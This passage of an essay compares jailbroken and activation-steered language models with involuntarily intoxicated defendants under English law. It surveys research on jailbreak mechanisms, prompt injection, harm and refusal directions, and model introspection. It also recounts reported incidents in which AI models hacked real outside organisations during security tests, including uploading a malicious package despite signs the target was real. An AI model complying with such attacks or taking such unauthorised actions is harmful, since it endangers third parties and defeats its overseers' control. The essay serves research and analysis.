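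| Retraining or editing | Someone with a copy of the weights | The network itself | A lasting change to the brain |

Steering is the closest match to a spiked drink. Researchers add a pattern to the model's internal activity while it works, and nothing in the conversation reveals it. When they stop, later replies can return to normal, although the model may still be reading what it wrote during steering. A change to the weights, by contrast, lasts. After enough retraining, it may be unclear whether an unaltered agent still exists to compare with the altered one.

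Planted instructions also resemble a spiked drink in how they reach the model. A model may open a web page for an ordinary reason, such as to summarise it, and the instructions hidden there come from someone who is neither the user nor the model. The comparison would work well if the court had to decide only who interfered. A jailbreak typed by the user is less like spiking because the message arrives openly.

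The tests in *Allen* and *Hardie*, which depend on what a person chose to take and what he knew about it, are harder to apply to the model's own part in the change. A model does not choose which messages it receives, so on that test alone almost every alteration would count as involuntary. But it does produce replies, which become part of what it reads next. If it agrees to play a character with no rules, and the game then goes much further than the first message suggested, its position is a little like Allen's, because it took part in the first step and misjudged where that would lead. *Hardie* is a better comparison if an apparently harmless input has an effect nobody would have expected.

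These comparisons say nothing about how the alteration works once it has begun, and that is where the analogy with drugs is weakest.

### A drug does not need to be understood

A jailbreak message often works because the model processes its meaning, whereas a sedative affects a man whether or not he understands what it is. For example, a user might falsely claim to be a doctor who needs to know a lethal dose to treat a patient. If the model answers, it has responded to a false reason. This is more like deceiving a person than drugging him, and nobody would call a pharmacist who believed the same story intoxicated.

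This is a good objection to treating all jailbreaks as drugs, but some inputs change behaviour without offering any reason for the change. The clearest examples are the meaningless strings that Marks and colleagues mention. These are text, like arguments, but do not seem to contain any claim or request.

Experiments outside jailbreaking show other ways a model's state can be altered. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", each time a model wrote it. Across 19 open models, between 62% and 97% of the affected replies became incoherent or repetitive, or got stuck on the odd word. An unexpected "scarf" gives a model no reason to stop answering a question about the alphabet, so the substitution acts somewhat like a drug. The comparison is imperfect because the odd word has a meaning, and some of the confusion may be a response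 to it.

Steering avoids this problem. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by adding to its activations a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states, such as sadness and fear. The model then had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara added a direction for sadness instead. The added direction contained no argument for deleting photographs. The result shows that a drug-like change can produce harmful choices, but not that a typed message can work the same way.

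One way to classify a jailbreak would be to reword it. If a false story about a doctor still works after rewording, it probably works through its meaning, whereas a string that fails when a few characters change probably depends on something else. The test is rough, since persuasion also depends on wording, but it would at least assess each prompt separately. Many jailbreaks may be mixed. An instruction to play a criminal, for example, has a meaning that the model must process, but it gives the model no reason to supply working instructions for a crime.

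### Can a model tell that someone has altered it?

On the tape that Penn made, Kingston asked whether there was something in his coffee. A model's own account would be similarly useful if it were reliable. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the reliability of such accounts on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first recorded the internal activity associated with a particular word by asking the model about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, added the recorded pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

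Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Without an injection, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The successful replies mentioned an injected thought before they named the word, so the model could not have inferred the injection by reading its own answer. Injecting the same patterns did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

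People whose drinks are spiked usually get no warning. When Lindsey likewise left out the explanation that an injection might occur and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to recognise the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

Another of his tests is closer to the question in *Kingston*. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the point where the word appeared, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern afterwards did not have this effect.

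It seems that the model was checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say, and that Lindsey had changed the trace. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and asked whether someone else had written the opening. It tended to answer correctly. When they replaced its stored record of the question with the record from a prompt that had asked about haggis, it largely stopped reporting the interference. Across five topics, the probability of a correct report was between 56% and 99% before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the other.

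Given these results, a model's statement that it meant to do something is weak evidence of where the intention came from, because whoever alters the model may also alter the record it consults.

Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment on open models, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 words and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the injection point, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 4% to 32%, and neither reported one when there was none. But they named the right word much less often, in at most 14% of replies. When Qwen named a wrong word, it chose "apple" three-quarters of the time. The models apparently detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. Some of the reports may also have come from a tendency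 to agree, since at one of the better settings Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands.

Post-training seems to strongly affect how well a model detects injections. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that a pretrained version of the open model Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. The post-trained version made no false claims but, at a low injection strength, detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the direction that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%. They think training a model to deny having thoughts may also stop it from reporting a change it has registered.

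Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the criticism most relevant to comparing drugs with prompts. Lindsey's models had to tell an injection from an ordinary trial, which a model could do by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject. Two open models that had done well on the original test often called this prompt change an injection. They could not reliably distinguish the two even when "someone manipulated the text" was an available answer. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. But a model's report that something is wrong is poor evidence of whether its internal activity or its prompt was altered.

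A model's failure to report interference is also poor evidence that none occurred. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. A simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly by reading the models' internal activity, so the information was present but did not appear in the reports. In Cetoli's test, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that someone had swapped a word. Models that did remark on the odd word tended to call it a typo, a joke or the user's mistake.

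For most jailbreaks, there is no need to rely on the model's account, because the conversation shows what the user typed. In Kingston's case, by contrast, nobody kept a sample of the coffee for the jury. Lindsey also points out that a model may detect that it has been jailbroken by reading its own strange replies. He does not count this as introspection, because an outsider could draw the same conclusion, but it could still give the model a chance to stop.

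A model that recognises interference does not always resist it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about trivial preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text favouring the option a model normally rejects. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether the text was its own, it identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. With stronger prompting it identified up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning. When they wrote the opening of its answer, however, it identified the interference but still went along with it in 28% of trials. In other trials it returned to its usual preference without identifying any interference.

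The researchers asked the model for its verdict only after it had answered, so these trials do not show that it knew about the interference and carried on anyway. If a model recognised a manipulation early in a long conversation and kept complying, it would be harder to call the later stages involuntary. Similarly, a man who tastes something odd in his spiked coffee has still been drugged involuntarily, but if he realises that it contains a drug and finishes the cup, he has chosen to take the rest.

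## Deciding whether there was intent

Once a court accepts that someone secretly drugged the defendant, it still has to decide whether he formed the intent the offence requires. If he did, the drugging does not clear him under *Kingston*. The matching question for a jailbroken model is whether it had anything like an intent to do the harmful thing. Researchers have a kind of evidence that no jury has about a person, because they can measure a model's internal activity while it reads a request and while it answers.

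### Intending an act and knowing that it is wrong

For many offences, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant intended to do the prohibited act, but not that he knew it was a crime or thought it wrong. Someone who deliberately breaks a law because he sincerely believes it is unjust still has the required intent.

Whether a defendant knew the facts matters much more often than whether he knew his act was wrong. The latter matters mainly in the insanity defence, which is open to a person who did not know his act was wrong because of a disease of the mind. An example of an offence that depends on knowing the facts is handling stolen goods, which requires that the defendant knew or believed the goods were stolen. A woman who intentionally buys a stolen bicycle is not guilty if she does not suspect it was stolen.

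A mistake about the facts can therefore defeat a charge, but English law limits reliance on drunken mistakes. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that a drunken mistake is generally no defence to a crime of basic intent, and that a man who gets drunk and wrongly thinks someone is attacking him cannot rely on that belief to claim self-defence. *Jaggard v Dickinson* (1981) is an exception. A drunk woman broke into the wrong house, believing it belonged to a friend who would not have minded, and she could rely on that belief because the criminal damage statute protects genuine beliefs about consent. The strict rules are aimed at people who chose to drink, so a man whose drink was spiked can presumably rely on an honest mistake.

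The judges in *Heard* and at Kingston's trial pointed out that forgetting is different from being mistaken and does not disprove intent. A chat model's lack of memory proves even less. Unless the product saves old conversations, the model generates any later denial of intent without a record of the harmful answer.

### What could count as intent in a model

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can discuss a machine's intent without deciding whether it has a mind. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds of their own. On this functional account, the question is whether the law should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether a contract binds the firm that used the system.

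They propose five factors. Two describe how the system behaves: whether it takes the initiative, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. The other three are whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. These may be good reasons to hold a company responsible, but they have little to do with the system's state, since a harmful answer is no more intentional when the model's workings are obscure or the user is a child.

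To test the behavioural factors, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a command that had just failed, and usually tried another approach. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Without being told to, they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

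A court would treat this sort of persistence in a person as evidence of purpose. It is less useful as evidence in jailbreak cases, because a model meets few obstacles in writing a single harmful reply, and because persistence at a task does not show whose idea the task was.

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer's states have only the meaning its designers and users give them. On that view a model has no intent of its own, just as a sentence's meaning doesn't belong to the paper it is written on. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be original, since a company's intent also comes from others. That is a good reply when deciding who should pay for the damage, but a weaker one when deciding what an act shows about the agent, because a company's intent comes from employees who really did intend things. The legal scholars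 Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the problem by treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions and holding the people behind them to a standard of reasonable care. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay also refuse to ascribe mens rea to AI, because they hold that punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame.

A narrower idea of functional intent is enough to compare a model with Kingston. A model functionally intends an act if its internal activity represents what it is about to produce and that representation guides the output, so that changing the representation would change the output. Suppose a model writes a fake letter from a bank. If its activity represents the letter as a fraud and it words the letter to fool the victim, it functionally intends to write a fraudulent letter. If its activity represents the letter as a sample for training bank staff,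 it functionally intends to write a training sample, even if the two letters are identical. This definition does not settle Searle's objection or cover desire or blame, but researchers can test whether a model meets it by reading and altering the model's internal activity.

### How researchers compute a direction

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long. The method for finding a direction in these lists is simple enough to show with lists of two numbers.

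Suppose two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. The arrow's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Researchers call this method a difference of means.

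To score a new request, researchers multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and add the results. A request at (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. That is closer to the average harmful request's score of 7.8 than to the average harmless one's 2.8, so the request looks harmful. Steering uses the same direction to change the activity. Adding five times the direction to the harmless average moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 6), which is the harmful average.

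Suppose that comparing refused with accepted requests gives a refusal direction of (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying its components by those of the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), and adding the products gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If a jailbreak moved a request from (5, 6) to (1, 9), its refusal score would fall from 0.4 to −4.6, while its harm score would stay at 7.8.

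The arithmetic picks up any difference between the two sets of examples, so it cannot show that a direction represents what it is named after. If the harmful requests happen to be blunt commands and the harmless ones chatty questions, the "harm" direction will partly track bluntness. Researchers therefore also alter the activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

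### Recognising harm and refusing

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a refusal direction in many open chat models. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. Many researchers then assumed that the same direction represented harmfulness. If so, a model that complied with a jailbreak would have stopped representing the request as harmful, and its internal state would not correspond to that of a man who knows what he is doing but has lost his restraint.

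Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, challenged that assumption by reading the activity at both the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input. The second comes slightly later because the software adds formatting markers after the request to show that it is the assistant's turn.

They then looked at cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but by the end of the input they resembled requests the model accepts. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first point and requests the model refuses at the second. The first reading therefore seems to track whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will accept it. In Llama 2, the cosine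 similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so a refusal alone cannot show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues designed what they call a reply-inversion test to tell the directions apart. They added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. The model therefore had to use an agreeable word to report harm and a refusing word to report that the request was safe.

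The model answered "No" when the request was about making a cake. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. The cake example only weakly supports this, because a signal that makes refusing words more likely would make "No" more likely anyway.

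The slides from Zhao and colleagues include a better test. Asked whether a request about making a bomb was harmful, the model answered "Certainly", and reversing the harm direction changed the answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No", although a signal that meant "this is dangerous" should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction looks more like a push towards negative words, whatever the question.

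Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but harm recognition stayed high for some of them. Zhao and colleagues also used harm recognition to detect successful jailbreaks. For persuasion attacks on the open model Qwen2, it identified 75% of the harmful prompts, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. In most of these cases, the activity in Qwen2 still marked the request as harmful, even though persuasion might be expected to work by making a request seem innocent.

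Similarly, they found that retraining models to accept harmful requests changed what the models did but left the harm signal largely intact. This fits the idea that a model's understanding of harm does not depend on safety training, which adds a restraint on top of that understanding.

### Three patterns in jailbroken models

Shei Pern Chua and colleagues extended this work in *HARC* (July 2026). They computed the directions from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection, and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They then measured how three types of successful jailbreak changed the two signals before the model started writing.

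Their results for Llama-3.1-8B show three patterns:

- Refusal suppressed. An attack that gave the model a persona left harm recognition high and lowered the refusal signal.
- Harm recognition suppressed. An attack that reworded the request pushed harm recognition below the level for ordinary harmless requests, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Both suppressed. An attack that disguised the request as computer code left both signals low, so that the request looked much like a harmless one.

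The rewording result is odd because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active at the end of the input. This does not fit Chua and colleagues' description elsewhere of successful attacks as generally suppressing refusal. Other researchers, whose work they cite, argue that refusal involves several related directions, including separate ones for role-play and hypothetical questions. If they are right, a single score could miss part of what determines the reply.

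The patterns were also less clear in the other main model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The code disguise again looked harmless, but the persona and rewording attacks both left moderate to high scores on both directions. Across five families of models, the two signals were most clearly separated before the answer in Llama and Gemma, and less so in Mistral and Qwen. So the patterns show ways a jailbreak can work, but they don't establish that every persona attack suppresses refusal in every model. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can use it on small open models like these but not on the leading commercial systems.

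Another problem is that the examples differ in much more than harmfulness, since AdvBench is a list of requests for forbidden things and UltraChat is conversation. Some of what Chua and colleagues call harm recognition may be sensitivity to the way people phrase such requests. A rewording attack changes that phrasing, so it could lower the score even if the model still fully understood the request.

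### Recognition that comes back during the answer

Chua and colleagues also measured both signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer, using new directions that they computed from answers instead of requests. With the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were now strong, close to their levels in other harmful answers. With the code disguise, harm recognition rose to a moderate level. So the harm-recognition signal could be missing while a model read a reworded request and then appear while it wrote the reply. According to Chua and colleagues, the refusal signal returned too late to change an answer already under way.

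English law has a close parallel in *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). A driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and was slow to move it when the policeman told him to. The court treated this as one continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intent partway through. Similarly, if a model recognises what it is writing after the first sentence and still writes another page, its innocent start does not excuse the rest.

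How far the parallel holds depends on what the returning signal means. The new harm direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and a model processes its own earlier words as it writes, so a high score may only reflect that the answer already contains harmful words. That would still be information about what the model is doing, but it does not show that the model could have used the information to stop.

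The training experiment gives some evidence that it could. Chua and colleagues retrained the models so that both signals rose together on harmful requests and answers, and stayed low on harmless ones. They also trained the models directly on examples of refusals, and penalised changes in how they handled harmless requests. This table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the retraining.

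| Type of attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The models did not become overcautious in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of needless refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and its average score on ability tests hardly changed. When Llama was trained on the same examples without linking the signals, attacks on it succeeded 15.7% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for the full method, and its rate of needless refusals rose to 23.9%.

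If training that links harm recognition to refusal stops an attack, some recognition was probably already present. The code disguise supports this reading, because it produced the weakest recognition and the training helped least against it. The success rates do not include the persona attack, which matters most for the comparison with Kingston because it left harm recognition high and lowered refusal. For that attack, Chua and colleagues show only that training moved the internal signals back towards those of an ordinary harmful request.

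The retraining also altered the models permanently, so it shows what a slightly different model could do with the information, whereas the original models continued writing despite having it.

### Disinhibited or deceived?

A model under a persona attack, with high harm recognition and low refusal, most closely matches Kingston as the defence described him. Its activity still represents the request as harmful, yet it writes the answer. The trial judge's direction about drugged intent would therefore defeat a plea that the model had no intent, at least if intent is understood functionally.

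The two cases differ in what was lost. Kingston said that he normally controlled a desire, whereas the reply-inversion test suggests that the refusal signal may be closer to a habit of saying no. If a receptionist who automatically turns callers away is given a script telling her to put them through, she loses the habit, but nobody would say that she has lost control of herself. To show that a model had lost something like self-control, researchers would need evidence that it was weighing reasons against the request and that the jailbreak stopped those reasons from having their usual effect.

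The model under the rewording attack is more like someone who has been deceived. Suppose a courier is told that a parcel of heroin contains flour, and she delivers it. She intends to deliver the parcel but does not know that it contains heroin, which is what makes the delivery a crime. Her self-control is normal, but she does not know she has a reason to use it. A deceived defendant may therefore have no case to answer, even though a disinhibited one is guilty.

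This comparison is also only partly accurate. The courier has a specific false belief, and one could ask her what she thought was in the parcel, but a low harm score does not reveal any belief. The model might have mistaken the request for schoolwork, or it might not have classified the request at all. The score might even be correct, if the reworded question is harmless and the harm appears only because the answer goes further than it needed to. When the model recognizes the harm again while answering and continues anyway, it is like a courier who sees powder leaking out of the parcel and keeps driving.

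The best comparison for the code disguise may be a clerk who copies out a message in a cipher he cannot read. He means to copy the symbols but doesn't know what they mean. Unlike the clerk, however, the model produced an answer that fitted the hidden request, so it must have worked out the content somewhere. Chua and colleagues computed their harm direction from requests in plain language, so it may miss the form that recognition takes when the request looks like a program. They suggest including disguised requests among the examples in future. Until someone does this, a low score on a disguised request is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the harm.

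### A false belief about the situation

False beliefs can also lead a model to do harm when nobody has jailbroken it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a setup error it did.

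These models had not lost a restraint they would normally have. The task was to attack a computer, and they attacked one. If their reasoning was sincere, they were wrong about what the computer was, like an actor who fires a real gun, thinking it is a prop.

Anthropic at first accepted roughly that explanation, because the models kept referring to a simulation in their written reasoning. In September 2026 it published a longer assessment and withdrew the claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them. The three incidents it studied closely were quite different from one another.

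Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. It had found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and in its reasoning it called the people in the database real users. When the investigators paused the record and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there, and this belief seems to have guided its actions. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it interfered with the site, which stayed at about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of what remained was only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

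This is functional intent in the narrow sense, because changing what the model took to be permitted changed what it did. The belief would also matter to an English court, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the defendant knew his access was unauthorised. A person who honestly thought he had permission would not be guilty of it. It is hard to say that Opus 4.7 honestly thought so, because when the investigators asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

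An unreleased research model came closer to an honest mistake. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then attacked several outside systems, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This looks like someone discovering a mistake, but when Anthropic replayed the episode from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off in every run when the investigators wrote into its reasoning that the company was real.

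Claude Mythos 5's conduct is the hardest to excuse. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by programmers, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in its reasoning during the incident. When investigators strengthened the evidence of reality just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replies admitting that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

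Gervais and Nay apply the American doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as a form of knowledge, to companies that release AI systems without testing them. English courts take a similar view of a defendant who suspects the truth but deliberately avoids confirming it. Mythos 5 resembles such a defendant in some ways. Early on, its reasoning included the observations that a security check seemed to belong to the real internet and that a real upload would be wrong, but one step later it concluded again that it was in a simulation. When it was told that nobody else would read its answers, 27% of them included an admission of possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

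Still, the doctrine requires a deliberate choice not to know, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Its tools for reading internal activity gave only weak hints. The model called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of them one tool translated its internal activity as a sign of reality, but that tool's translations sometimes include invented details. Recklessness, Anthropic's word, fits the evidence better. A person who notices a serious chance that the gun is loaded and carries on can be guilty of manslaughter without intending to kill.

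These models misunderstood their situation, or convinced themselves of something false about it, and better information sometimes changed what they did, so none of this makes the incidents a case of disinhibition.

### Recognising harm is not aiming at it

A high harm score shows at most that a model registered what kind of request it received, which is not enough to establish that it intended a harmful result. In English law, a person intends a result if he acts in order to bring it about. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury in a murder case may also find intent if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the act and the defendant knew that it was.

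A model that writes out dangerous instructions is far from either standard. The instructions harm no one unless the user acts on them, and most people who test jailbreaks never do. The nearest English offence is probably assisting a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007. One version requires a belief that the crime will be committed and that one's act will help. The harm direction does not measure that belief, because it separates harmful types of request from harmless ones. A novelist's question about poison may therefore score much like a poisoner's.

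The touching Kingston intended was itself the harm to the boy. With most jailbreaks, the measurements can support only the conclusion that the model intended to write the answer and recognized, to some degree, what sort of answer it was. Determining whether the model had any harmful aim of its own requires different tests.

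## What intoxicated behaviour shows about people

People quote the Latin saying *in vino veritas*, "in wine there is truth", when someone drunk does something that seems revealing. The saying combines two claims. The first is that the drunk person acted on a wish he already had, and the second is that this wish is more truly his than the restraint that normally stops him from acting on it. Psychologists can test the first claim, at least indirectly, by studying what alcohol does to self-control, but the second may not be a factual claim.

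### Weaker brakes or a narrower view

On one account, alcohol weakens the ability to stop a response. Suppose a man resents a colleague but stays polite when sober. After several drinks, his resentment is the same but he finds it harder to hold back, so he should be more likely to insult the colleague wherever they meet.

In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed a different account, which they called alcohol myopia. They argued that alcohol reduces how much people can take in at once, so whatever is most prominent influences them too much. *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* explains that something can be prominent because it stands out in the surroundings, like a red dot among white ones, or because it is already active in the person's mind.

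If this is right, what the man does depends on what is most prominent to him. If the colleague is boasting, the man will probably insult him. If their manager is also there, the most prominent thing may be the risk to his job, and he may restrain himself as well as he would sober. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, a review of the research, draws the same implication for aggression, that a provoked drunk person need not turn violent if a peaceful response is the most prominent one.

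Alcohol myopia also allows for a desire that the person didn't have before drinking. Suppose a stranger bumps into the man at the bar. If he were sober, he would see that the crowd was pushing and think no more about it, but because he is drunk, he notices only the shove and wants to hit the stranger. His anger is real, but he had no old grudge for the drink to release.

*Why Some but Not Others?* applies a later, more specific version of the theory, the inhibition conflict model, to sexual risk-taking. It explains that alcohol should affect behaviour most when a person has both a strong impulse and a strong reason to resist it. Someone with a weak impulse has little to restrain, and someone with a strong impulse and weak restraint would probably do the same thing sober. The model therefore implies that if a person behaves very differently drunk and sober, both his desire and his restraint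 were strong.

### Stopping on command and stopping by choice

The usual laboratory measure of restraint is the stop-signal task. People press a key as quickly as they can in response to something on a screen, but on some trials a signal means they should hold back. Researchers can estimate how long a person needs to stop by varying how late the signal comes.

Liu, Grasman and colleagues (2020), in *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition*, tested 106 young adults. A third of them drank vodka and orange juice, which brought them to about half the English drink-drive limit. The others drank either plain water or a placebo that smelled and tasted of alcohol. All the participants pressed buttons to sort strings of letters into words and non-words, but on a quarter of the trials the letters turned red and they had to avoid pressing anything.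 Overall, alcohol did not make them slower to stop.

The same people also did a task in which nobody told them when to stop. They followed a moving bottle with the mouse and, for 20 seconds, could give up whenever they felt the urge. Carrying on always earned 60 points, worth a few cents. Giving up usually earned fewer points but added a ticket in a draw for a €10 voucher. At any moment, those who had drunk alcohol were about 32% less likely to stop than those who had not.

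Moderately drunk people could therefore obey an instruction to stop about as well as sober people, but they stopped less often on their own initiative. A person resisting a temptation usually has to stop on his own initiative, since no signal tells him to. The comparison is loose, because there was nothing wrong with following the bottle. Liu and colleagues suggest that alcohol may have narrowed attention to the bottle or made people keener on the immediate reward. They could not tell whether alcohol weakened the act of stopping or made people less likely to attempt it. This uncertainty is important when judging a person, because someone who tried to resist an impulse and failed is different from someone who never thought to resist it.

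Other results are mixed, but the pattern fits the conflict model fairly well. According to Liu and colleagues, nearly half of the studies using the stop-signal task found no overall effect of alcohol, whereas every study using a cued go/no-go task found one. In the cued task, people get a hint about whether they will probably have to press a key, and the hint is sometimes wrong. When it wrongly suggests that they will, they prepare to press and then have a stronger impulse to overcome.

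Alcohol also makes eye movements harder to hold back. *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain* (2025) describes a test in which people had to look away from a target instead of at it. They made more mistakes after both low and high doses of alcohol, but not after a placebo. However, Riedel, Wolff and colleagues (2021), in *Acute alcohol does not impair attentional inhibition*, used the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. Alcohol made them worse at the test overall, but it did not increase the extra difficulty from the conflicting word.

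Alcohol seems to weaken some kinds of restraint rather than a single general capacity for it. These experiments measure split-second responses and small choices. They support the idea that a drunk person may fail to check an impulse, but provide little evidence about how long the person has had it.

### Do people become someone else when they drink?

Many drinkers say that their personality changes when they are drunk. Rachel Winograd and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports* (2017). They first asked 156 people to describe their typical sober and drunk personalities. Two weeks later the participants came to the laboratory in groups of three or four friends, and half of them drank enough vodka and Sprite to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.09%, slightly over the English driving limit. The groups then worked through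 puzzles and discussion questions designed to bring out different traits. The participants rated themselves during the session, and between 5 and 17 trained observers rated each of them from video.

The drinkers reported changes in all five of the traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They felt less conscientious, less agreeable and less open to experience, but more extraverted and emotionally stable. The observers reliably saw a difference only in extraversion, rating the drinkers as more sociable, assertive and active than the people who had drunk only Sprite.

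Winograd thinks the drinkers and the observers may both have been partly right, since a drinker can feel changes that nobody else can see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think* adds that the researchers could not rule out the effect of people's expectations about what they are like when drunk. Either way, "I was a different person" is weak evidence that a drinker's character had changed. Trained observers could not reliably see a change in agreeableness or conscientiousness, the traits closest to moral character.

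A pleasant afternoon of puzzles with friends doesn't test hidden desires, though, because it gives people little to resist. An intoxicated man could seem only a bit louder than usual there and still do something out of character later, when alone with someone he wanted to hurt.

### Valium and similar sedatives

Valium is a benzodiazepine, one of a class of sedatives that normally make people calm and sleepy. Occasionally these drugs have nearly the opposite effect and make the patient talkative, restless or hostile, which doctors call a paradoxical reaction. They can also prevent people from forming new memories.

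Paradoxical reactions to benzodiazepines are rare. *Paradoxical Reaction to Alprazolam in an Elderly Woman*, a case report, puts them at under 1% of patients. *Hypersensitivity Reactions to Benzodiazepines Used for Perioperative Premedication* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.86% for patients sedated for an endoscopy, but 30.7% for patients who had reacted this way before. The difference suggests that some people are physically prone to these reactions. Flumazenil, which blocks benzodiazepines, can end an episode quickly. Two people with the same desires and the same self-control could therefore take the same dose and behave quite differently.

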